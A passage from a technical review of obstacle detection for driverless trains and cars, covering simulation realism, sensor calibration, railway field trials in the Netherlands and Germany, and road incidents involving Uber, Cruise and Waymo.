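These losses may not apply directly to a real vehicle. The detectors were weak even when trained and tested on the same rig, where the best of them, BEVFusion, had an average mAP of only 16.3%. The simulation also left out lens distortion and colour differences between cameras, so real losses could be larger.

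*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports a significant loss of accuracy when simulated cameras moved from a subcompact car to an SUV. LiDAR detectors also get much worse when the sensor arrangement changes, according to *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025). A railway that has tested a component on one type of train should therefore test it again before using it on another.

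Bader and colleagues also developed a way to measure the difference between two rigs using only the cameras' calibration data. Its ranking of unseen rigs correlated with the ranking by actual loss at 0.72 to 0.80 for three of the four detectors, but at only 0.10 for the fourth. The measure could help a railway decide which type of train to test first, but it does not reliably predict the size of the loss.

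### Dirt, vibration, calibration and delay

Performance can also change over time on a single vehicle. Dirt or a droplet on the lens blocks the same part of each image. On straight track, a person ahead stays near the same point in the image as the train approaches, so a dirty patch there can hide the person for most of the approach, which is too long for a tracker to fill in the missing detections.

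Vibration can blur images, and over months it can shift a sensor slightly in its mounting. The software then calculates positions with outdated calibration values. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a report on a robot perception competition, notes that small errors of this kind can shift all estimated positions in the same direction. If a camera turns 0.5° sideways, an object 50 m away appears about 0.44 m to one side of its true position. The Dutch train stops for people within half a metre of the track, so an error of that size could affect whether it stops or only slows down.

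A pair of cameras is even more sensitive if one turns relative to the other. If the cameras are 1 m apart and one turns by 0.1°, the software could place a person 50 m away at about 46 m or 55 m, depending on the direction of the turn. An estimate of 55 m would make the train brake too late.

Image compression discards fine detail to reduce the amount of data that the cameras send to the computer. A nearby person remains easy to recognise, but a person only 20 pixels tall may blend into the background. Training images from online videos are already compressed, often with different settings from those on the train. Developers should therefore test the detector with the compression that the vehicle will use.

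The vehicle's computer may also be less powerful than the one in the laboratory. Developers can make a network smaller and faster by storing its parameters with fewer digits (quantization), removing some of its connections (pruning) or training a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). Each method may change which obstacles the network misses. Participants in a 2026 study of testing practices at several companies, *In the Driver's Seat*, described using these methods and then repeating their simulation tests.

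A slower computer also adds delay. If it takes 0.3 seconds longer than the laboratory computer, the train travels another 2.8 m at 34 km/h before it starts to brake.

### Can simulation supply the missing conditions?

The main response to these problems is to create the missing conditions in a simulator or with generated images. Its weakness is the reality gap, the difference between a simulated test and the same test in the real world.

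*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the gap between simulation and reality can mislead developers. A simulation that is easier than reality hides real failures, which creates false confidence. Unrealistic defects in a simulation cause false alarms, and engineers then spend time on failures that would never happen on the road. The paper reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor realism and driving behaviour, so most do not show whether more realistic images lead to more reliable test results.

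Real and simulated LiDAR data can differ considerably. *RealDriveSim* (2025) reports results for a network that labels each point in a LiDAR scan, tested on real road scans from the SemanticKITTI dataset. The network's mean IoU was 60.3% when trained on real scans and 20.4% when trained on the synthetic dataset SynLiDAR. For people, the score fell from 63.4% to 12.4%. These figures concern training on synthetic data, but the same differences could distort tests in simulation, where a detector trained on real scans might do badly for reasons that do not apply on the road.

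Generated images raise a similar problem. In *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023) used a generative network to turn 1,360 railway test images into cloudy, sunny, snowy and night scenes. The objects stayed in the same places, so the original labels still applied. They then tested a network that assigns every pixel to a class, such as people or rails. The table gives the IoU for three classes.

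| Class | Original | Cloudy | Sunny | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Vehicles on rails | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Rail tracks | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Part of the drop at night may come from the generated images. Decker and colleagues found significant visual defects in scenes with buildings, people and cars. The scores for people fell even in the cloudy and sunny versions, although daylight should not make people much harder to see. The study suggests that the network has a weakness at night, but confirming it would require real night images.

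Adding virtual obstacles to real recordings avoids some of these defects, because the track and background remain real. *OSDaR-AR* takes this approach for railways, on the grounds that simulator data cannot fully replace real data. The inserted objects must still match their surroundings. When Guo and Rambach adjusted the colours and lighting of pasted obstacles, mAP on real images rose from 58.3% to 62.1%, but noticeable differences in shadows, lighting and scale remained.

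Mixed reality adds virtual objects to the sensor data of a real moving vehicle. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that mixed reality produced sensor data closer to real data than full simulation did. Full simulation differed most from real data in the camera images. However, the objects were usually only 40 to 120 cm from the vehicle, so the result may not hold at the distances at which trains need to detect objects.

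### Checking a simulator against real recordings

To check a simulator, engineers record a real scene and measure the position of each object. They then recreate the scene in the simulator with the same camera position, objects and light, and run the same detector on both versions without retraining it. If the simulator is a good substitute, the detector should find and miss the same objects at similar distances in both. Engineers need to repeat the comparison for each important condition, because a simulator that reproduces sunny days well may produce unrealistic rain.

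Schnitzer and colleagues turn this into two formal requirements. Their work is part of safe.trAIn, the German project on driverless regional trains, and builds on a list of AI safety concerns, which are problems specific to AI that could make a system unsafe. Developers divide each concern into goals, then set requirements that the evidence either meets or fails. Schnitzer and colleagues work through three concerns for a network that marks the track in camera images.

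| Concern | What developers must show | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate data labels | The labels are accurate, and the remaining errors have little effect | People check a sample of labels; developers compare networks trained on accurate and inaccurate labels |
| Problems with synthetic data | The network treats real and synthetic images similarly | Developers compare its scores and internal activity on both kinds of image |
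| Lack of robustness | The network works in all specified conditions, and a search finds no unknown weaknesses | It reaches a minimum score in each condition and on examples from the search |

The broader list also includes data that change after deployment, poor design choices and networks that people cannot understand. The conditions specified for robustness include sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, partly hidden objects, and dust, droplets or defects on the lens. A separate minimum score for each condition prevents good results on clear days from hiding bad results in fog.

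For synthetic data, the first requirement is that the network's scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a set amount:

|P(real) − P(synthetic)| ≤ ε,

where P is the score and ε is the largest acceptable difference. The two sets must contain the same mix of conditions. In the earlier example, a real set with 5% rainy nights would give a miss rate of 1.95% and a synthetic set with 30% would give 6.7%, even if the simulation were perfect. Different mixes could also cancel out a real fault in the simulator.

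Similar scores can be a coincidence, so the second requirement is to compare the activity of the network's neurons on the two sets. Large differences suggest that the network processes synthetic images differently. The paper leaves the limits for both comparisons to experts in safety, AI and railways.

Developers may also have to simulate the difficult conditions used in the robustness tests, for example by darkening real images. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that developers must then show that the altered images are realistic too. This requires at least some real recordings of those conditions.

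*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that produces similar outputs for real and synthetic images uses the same evidence in both. For example, a model might steer correctly by following the edge of the road in a real image but by responding to a defect in the sky in a synthetic one. The simulated test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves on a real road.

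One study compared which parts of real and synthetic road images mattered most to three existing models, which estimated the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. It used 96 real images and synthetic versions of each from ten image generators. To find the important parts of an image, the researchers searched for small changes that would shift a model's output by a set amount.

If a real and a synthetic image looked alike or produced similar outputs, that was at best a weak sign that a model had used the same parts of both. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and output but poorly for whether the model used the same parts. The outputs also often differed. With the basic generator, the drivable areas that the model marked in the real and synthetic images had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.38.

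None of the study's three models detected obstacles, and its 96 images came from only three road scenes. Two methods of finding the important parts of an image agreed on the ranking of the generators for only one model. The study gives good reason to check more than a model's output, but it does not establish a reliable way to do so.

### Simulation for railways

A German Aerospace Center study of railway simulation by Wild and colleagues lists nine requirements for a simulator that tests perception. These include covering the whole operational design domain, modelling physical motion realistically, giving all sensors a consistent view of the scene, matching real maps, and testing whether the detector's confidence values are reliable. They found partial solutions to most of the requirements but no simulator that meets all nine.

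Talwar and others studied differences between places using real and synthetic road data based on German and American maps. Wild and colleagues propose recording the actual line, which is more practical for a railway than for a car maker because the route is usually fixed and open to the developers before service begins. However, a recording shows the line only as it was at the time, so developers would need to update the model after construction work and make further recordings to capture snow or bare trees.

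Existing software also lacks some basic railway features. Wild and colleagues recommend the Open Simulation Interface, a car-industry standard for exchanging data between simulators. It can represent a three-colour traffic light but cannot adequately describe railway signals, and it has no object classes for rails, sleepers or switches. The proposed method is still a concept, and evaluating it would require a perception system to test and a stretch of track that has been both recorded and modelled.

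## What have railway field trials shown?

Field trials have shown that, at low speed and in good weather, a driverless train can detect a person, another train or a buffer stop and brake in time, but not how often a train in service would miss an obstacle. The Dutch trial of 2025 produced some of the most detailed results, but its train met few obstacles, and the team had placed or expected most of them.

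### The Dutch runs

Between June and September 2025, the Dutch train made 49 autonomous runs on the 8 km line between Hengelo and Enschede. The runs covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, at an average speed of 40 km/h. The line has two tracks, one intermediate station and three level crossings, and it also carries regional, intercity, international and freight trains. The test train carried no passengers.

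The figure of 49 excludes runs made to check the system, demonstrations, and runs that a driver had to make manually because of technical or operational problems, so it cannot be used to calculate how often attempted runs succeeded.

A safety driver was on board throughout, a test supervisor could also stop the train, and engineers from CAF provided technical support. In some tests, a remote driver 116 km away in Utrecht watched by video, braked the train and took control of it.

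All the runs took place in daylight and mostly in dry weather, with a few spells of light to moderate rain. The team focused on normal operation and did not set out to test emergencies or track or train failures. It did confirm that the train braked when the perception computer had a fault, but that test does not cover cases where the computer works normally and still misses a person.

The first week of moving tests was difficult because several new systems had to work together and maintenance on the line kept changing the track layout that the software relied on. The safety driver sometimes had to take over because the train had lost its position, could not restart after a station stop or conflicted with another train's timetable. By the start of the second and final week, the team had a reasonably stable version and made only minor changes after that. An observer counted the interventions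 on each run, but Braakman and colleagues do not report the totals.

### How far away could the train detect an obstacle?

The train had two groups of sensors: the pair of cameras that the software used in the moving tests, and a box containing a LiDAR, a short-range camera, a long-range camera and a thermal camera. The team measured the detection range of both groups with the train parked in Amersfoort, on several days with sun, cloud and light rain.

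| Obstacle | Camera pair | Sensor box with LiDAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 50 m | 70 m |
| Another train | 70 m | 90 m |
| Buffer stop | 70 m | 90 m |

The trial's summary combines these results into ranges of 50 to 70 m for people and 70 to 90 m for trains and buffer stops. Only the lower figures apply to the moving tests, because the sensor box was inactive during them. The moving tests also did not show whether one type of sensor would detect what another had missed, although the original design called for different sensors and algorithms to be used together.

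Most of the sensor box's extra range came from its long-range camera. The resolutions and fields of view in the trial report imply that a 1.7 m person would be about 46 pixels tall in the camera pair's images at 50 m, but only 9 pixels tall at 247 m, the distance the train needs to stop from 80 km/h. The same person would be about 50 pixels tall at 247 m in the long-range camera's images.

The long-range camera could therefore show a person in enough detail at that distance, at least in clear air. However, beyond 90 m the LiDAR returned too few points, if any, for the software to locate an object. The camera's field of view is also only 16° wide, so if it points straight ahead, the track 247 m away falls outside the image in curves with a radius under about 900 m.

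The team measured the range for a person using the mannequin in its reflective vest, which a trespasser on the open line probably would not wear. They did not measure the range for a child, a person lying down or someone in dark clothes, and they did not test at night. Braakman and colleagues expect vests and buffer stops to be easier to detect in the dark because they reflect light, but they base this on preliminary recordings and CAF's internal tests.

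### Were there really no false negatives?

Braakman and colleagues write that "No False Negative was reported during the tests", and they limit this result to low speeds on a yard track. The result covers a small number of encounters. The team made at least ten runs with a mannequin placed on a yard track at Enschede, at 20 km/h in daylight and dry weather. Most other encounters were with buffer stops or trains waiting to be coupled, and the train stopped at least 15 m short of them.

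These were easy encounters. Buffer stops are large and do not move, and the software could check their positions against a digital map. A coupling run always ends at a train. Even with the mannequin, ten successful runs are weak evidence, because a detector that missed one mannequin in ten on average would still have about a 35% chance of detecting all ten if the runs were independent.

The result also applies to the system after the team corrected its early faults. In the first tests, safety drivers had to intervene as the train approached obstacles. Braakman and colleagues attribute this to problems with the collision avoidance system, which includes the perception component and the software that decides when to brake, and to problems integrating that system with the rest of the train.

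These interventions could have had two causes. The detector may have reported the obstacle in time but the train failed to brake, in which case perception worked and the fault was elsewhere. Or the detector may have reported the obstacle too late, which counts as a miss even if the obstacle later appeared on the screen. The published results do not break down the interventions by cause.

The detector can also miss an obstacle without anyone noticing. The observer on the train noted faults and concerns, and the system recorded video from the camera pair whenever the train was moving. Braakman and colleagues do not describe checking the video for obstacles that the detector had not reported, or keeping an independent record of the people and objects near the line. The detector may therefore have missed obstacles even though no false negatives were reported.

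The detector missed some distant and crowded objects in the validation images. The team considered these misses unimportant because the detector found the most relevant obstacles in the test scenarios. This is reasonable at 20 km/h, because the train can stop within 20 m and has time to detect an obstacle as it gets closer. At higher speeds, the train needs to detect obstacles from farther away.

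The validation images are also a weak test because they came from the same static and moving tests as the training images. Images taken a second apart can be almost identical, so a detector may do well on one because it was trained on the other. Braakman and colleagues do not explain how they divided the images. Even if they divided them by day, both sets would show the same yards and line in the same season.

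The team also ranked errors by severity, giving the highest rating to missed obstacles that could damage the train. It rated a missed person as high impact too, but noted that the train would not be damaged. An operator responsible for public safety would have to rank a missed person at least as high as damage to the train.

### False positives at platforms and in curves

The train often slowed unnecessarily in stations because people were standing near the platform edge, behind the safety line but inside the 1.5 m zone. The other false positives were the trains on neighbouring tracks in curves, mentioned earlier.

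The trial's summary presents the speed reductions at platforms as evidence that the safety zones worked correctly, while the results section lists them as false positives. Both descriptions are understandable, because the detector correctly found people close to the track and the software followed its rule, but the people were not in the train's path. Testers need to decide before the test how to count such cases, or the same run could count as either a success or a failure.

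Braakman and colleagues do not report how many false positives occurred or how much time was lost to them, so an operator cannot tell whether the delays would be acceptable on a busy line. Narrowing the zone would reduce the delays, but the train would then react later to someone stepping off the platform.

### The train ran faster than it could see

The team calculated the train's stopping distance from six speeds, assuming a one-second delay and full braking on dry track. The last column below adds the speed at which the train would hit a person detected 50 m away, under the same assumptions.

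| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 km/h | 1.4 m | 0.9 m | 3 m | No impact |
| 10 km/h | 2.8 m | 3.5 m | 7 m | No impact |
| 20 km/h | 5.6 m | 14.0 m | 20 m | No impact |
| 34 km/h | 9.4 m | 40.4 m | 50 m | No impact |
| 40 km/h | 11.1 m | 56.1 m | 68 m | 22 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 22.2 m | 224.5 m | 247 m | 75 km/h |

At the yard's speed limit of 20 km/h, the train has 30 m to spare. But the limit in stations is 40 km/h, and the train needs 68 m to stop from that speed. Braakman and colleagues point out that a train near its stopping point is already braking. This helps at the far end of a platform, but less if someone steps onto the track where the train enters the station.

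The train went much faster on the rest of the line, but the trial report gives conflicting top speeds for the moving tests. One passage gives 80 km/h, while two others give 125 km/h, the line's speed limit. The average of 40 km/h doesn't show which is right, because it includes acceleration, braking and a station stop. From 125 km/h, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of about 583 m, and the train would still be travelling at about 123 km/h when it hit a person detected 50 m ahead.

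At either top speed, the perception component could not have prevented a collision with a person on the track. Safety depended on the safety driver and the line's ordinary protections, such as signals and level crossing equipment. The fast sections of the 392 km therefore tested automatic driving but provided little evidence about obstacle detection.

Using the sensor box would not have solved the problem. Its detection range of 70 m for people would have let the train stop from about 41 km/h, only 7 km/h more than with the camera pair. The gain is small because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

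Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h on the rest of the route. A run would then take at least 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes in the trial. That might be acceptable for moving an empty train at a quiet time, but such a slow train would be harder to fit between faster ones on a busy line.

The trial was meant mainly to test automatic operation as a whole, including perception. It showed that the train could follow a timetable, couple and uncouple, and stop for expected obstacles in a yard. Braakman and colleagues state that the system is neither complete nor ready for service.

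### AutomatedTrain: a driverless train and a shadow-mode train

The German project AutomatedTrain, which ran from July 2023 to September 2026, dealt with the narrower task of moving empty trains between a depot and a station. Its nine partners included the infrastructure company DB InfraGO, Siemens Mobility and Bosch Engineering. They fitted two trains with nearly identical sensors but different software.

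One of the test trains was a Siemens Mireo regional train, which ran without a driver's input. The AutomatedTrain partners presented the results on 8 September 2026 at a site of the railway company HVLE in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). They had also tested the train at Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. The partners' handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), gives a maximum speed of 40 km/h and describes the setting as a "protected environment", with only a safety driver on board.

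Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* instead described the demonstration as taking place on an open rail network. The difference matters because a protected site has fewer unexpected obstacles than an open network.

The other train, a Class 430 from the Stuttgart suburban railway, ran on the public network with a driver in control. The vehicle is not authorised for driverless running there, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026), so its obstacle detection worked in shadow mode. The project tested driverless operation in a protected environment and perception on a public line, but did not combine the two.

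*Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, 2026) describes the conversion of a Class 430 S-Bahn train for the AutomatedTrain project. Its sensors included six LiDAR units, two infrared cameras, radar, ultrasound and cameras behind the windscreen. Commissioning began in October 2025 at a site near Berlin, where a driver took the train towards obstacles on the track at up to 20 km/h.

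In February 2026, the train moved to the Stuttgart area and began recording on the line between Esslingen and Kirchheim. The sensors produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, or 5.4 terabytes an hour. Even with this much data, finding what the detector missed requires comparing its reports with what was there.

An assessment of the conversion examined 50 points and found that none of the safety-related changes was significant, which means the new equipment did not make the train less safe to drive. The assessment did not show how well the train detects obstacles, because the detection system had no access to the controls.

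The partners could also use the two trains to test whether a detector works on a different vehicle. They placed the sensors in similar positions so that they could run each train's software on the other's recordings. The trains' fronts have different shapes, so the positions could not match exactly, and the partners had to convert the data to a common coordinate system. Weinbeer and colleagues describe the method but give no results. Results would be useful because most detectors in the simulated road tests described earlier performed badly when the cameras changed.

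### Detecting obstacles without AI

AutomatedTrain's safety functions did not rely on machine learning. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), the partners chose this approach because of current standards and to simplify approval. The system treats every object on the track the same way, whether it is a person, a fallen tree or a box. Because it does not classify objects, it is, unlike the Dutch detector, not limited to four classes.

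The system does not classify objects, so it distinguishes obstacles from normal railway equipment by comparing the sensor data with a digital map. If the map is out of date, the train may brake for a new signal post. More dangerously, the system might mistake an obstacle close to a mapped object for that object.

When the system detects an obstacle, it calculates the braking distance, sounds the horn and, depending on where the object is, applies the normal or emergency brakes. The train does not restart by itself. Staff in the control centre decide what to do next, because the partners consider a person's judgement quicker and more reliable than the current technology. This prevents the train from restarting just because the system no longer detects someone, but staff must attend to each false positive.

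The project also excluded level crossings and did not require the system to detect other trains, because signalling keeps trains apart. These limits are sensible for a first use in depots, but they mean the demonstration provides little evidence about driverless running on an ordinary regional line, and none that a learned detector is safe enough to replace a driver.

### What a press release leaves out

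Siemens Mobility announced in *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that the train "independently detects obstacles and reacts appropriately". This would be true whether the train had stopped for one large box at walking pace or for a thousand different obstacles at 40 km/h. The table compares the figures in the announcement with those in the Dutch report.

| Information | Dutch report | Siemens announcement |
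| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of runs and distance | 49 runs, about 392 km | Not given |
| Top speed | 80 or 125 km/h | Not given |
| Light and weather | Daylight, mostly dry | Not given |
| Detection range for a person | 50 m with the camera pair | Not given |
| Tests with a mannequin | At least 10 | Not given |
| Missed obstacles | None reported | Not given |
| False positives | Described but not counted | Not given |
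| Driver interventions | Described but not counted | Not given |

Neither the press release nor the partners' longer, more technical handbook gives detection ranges, the number of obstacles or the number of misses. Readers can conclude that the train completed its demonstrations, but without these figures they cannot estimate its encounter miss rate or compare it with the Dutch train.

Trial reports would improve most by including the number of encounters and misses, with the speed and conditions for each group of tests. Readers could then tell whether "no misses" came from ten encounters or ten thousand. A detection range also needs to specify the object and how consistently the system must detect it, because a system that once detected a train at a given distance may not regularly detect a person at that distance.

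### Earlier trials and the Czech regional line

A sensor on a train cannot detect objects around a curve or behind a building, however long its range. To address this, SMART2, a European research project that began in 2019, combined sensors on a locomotive with others beside the track and on a drone, and carried out field tests in Serbia. A sensor at a level crossing can detect a stranded car before the train comes into view, but each site needs its own equipment and a reliable link to the train. Braakman and colleagues also recommend trackside sensors for curves and level crossings.

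The European programme behind the Dutch trial also planned demonstrations with the experimental railcar EDITA on a Czech regional line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (Europe's Rail, 2025) describes the plan, which continues tests of automatic train operation that an earlier European programme carried out in late 2023.

Four companies, AŽD, Alstom, Faiveley and Indra, agreed to supply equipment. Where several of them supply the same type of component, the tests are meant to show whether a railway could replace one supplier's product with another's. Two products that fit the same connections may still miss different obstacles, so each would need its own perception tests.

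The planned tests include reacting to an obstacle, sounding the horn, recognising distant signals and identifying which track the train is on. One scenario has livestock, other animals or objects on or near the track, most of which are not covered by the Dutch detector's four classes. In others, the train slows down in bad weather or before an unprotected level crossing.

For each scenario, the plan sets out the starting conditions, the steps and the expected result. This makes it harder to explain away a poor result afterwards. For example, if the expected result is that the train stops at least 15 m from an obstacle, a stop at 5 m is a failure even without a collision.

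## What has public-road operation revealed that earlier testing missed?

Public-road operation has revealed failures that depend on unusual combinations of circumstances. In many of the best-documented cases, the sensors detected the object, but the software misclassified it, mispredicted its movement or chose the wrong response. Most of the evidence comes from two US agencies: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and receives manufacturers' recall reports.

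### Tempe: an obstacle detected but misunderstood

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

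| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
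| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was about 107 m from the woman when its radar first detected her. At 71 km/h, it would have needed about 48 m to stop, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

Each time the software changed her classification, it started tracking her as a new object without using her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

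The system did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, so the encounter as a whole was a miss. A score that counted detected objects frame by frame, whatever their class, could still have been high for most of the approach.

The braking rules made the outcome worse. Stopping in the remaining distance would have required braking at more than 8 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. When an emergency required braking beyond those limits, the software withheld braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. If the software still could not prevent the collision after that second, it only slowed the car gently.

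The car hit her at 63 km/h. If it had braked as hard as its limits allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the braking force would have built up so slowly. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or up to 900,000 km if each run covered the full loop. Operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks and had trained for this with moving dummies. The staff knew of the hazard, but the software's design did not properly account for it. The fleet's crash record gave little warning because in 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car.

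Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the known fault, but not that the software had no others.

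### The limits of a safety driver

Uber's operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site.

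The system did not warn the operator when it began to withhold braking, and its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and repeated uneventful runs can make a person less watchful, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A more reliable system could make the problem worse, because its operator would have less to do.

Uber had also removed some of the protection against inattention by reducing the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, even after catching 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. After the crash, it restored the second person and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

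The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had disabled it because of possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results may be too favourable because the simulations assumed ideal sensors. Uber later resolved the conflicts and kept the Volvo system on during tests.

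### San Francisco: failure after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's sensors detected the first collision, and the car slowed slightly before hitting her.

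The Cruise robotaxi then moved forward instead of making an emergency stop and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m. She survived with injuries. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors from Exponent's report: the system failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

Perception contributed to the dragging, but a test that ends at impact could not have revealed this. Testers also need to check whether a vehicle recognises that it has hit someone and stays where it is.

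Exponent's findings appeared in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Outside researchers had to rely on a redacted version. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise halted its operations.

### Waymo: poles, gates and flood water

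On 21 May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety driver on board hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how harmful a collision would be.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision also required that the map have no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, that the pole be in the car's intended path, and that nothing else nearby make the car keep clear. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post, suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and notes that peer review, simulation and road testing had all missed the low score. Tests that change only one condition at a time can easily miss a fault like this. Waymo updated the software and the map within 16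 days.

Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the system detected or responded to the barriers, so some may not have been perception failures. NHTSA said several incidents in its wider investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025).

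A 2026 recall addressed a fault in how Waymo's cars respond to flood water. On 20 April, an empty car detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 64 km/h limit, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company introduced a temporary remedy the same day by stopping operations at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way can protect the public before engineers have a permanent fix.

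### School buses: a fault introduced by an update

A software update can make a vehicle fail in a situation it previously handled well. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses. After the update, cars that were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were in its way, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had detected the bus and begun to yield, so the fault was in prediction and planning.

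Waymo found the first known case through monitoring on 22 September, soon after widely deploying the update. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. They updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The fault led to 12 citations but no collisions. Waymo's safety chief claimed the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

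On 12 January 2026, however, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, for a different reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, as preliminary findings, that the car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo car may have needed help because its perception was uncertain, but the wrong answer came from a person.

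In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before, so the higher number of violations does not show that the fix failed. Investigators would need to compare the share of encounters with stopped buses that ended in a violation before and after the fix.

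### Construction zones and a hidden police officer

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in six events, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that cars entered construction zones because they did not recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes, cars running the same software can all make the same one, so seven cars entering a construction area on one day are closer to one failure repeated seven times than to seven independent failures.

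Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June update evidently did not cover every kind of closure.

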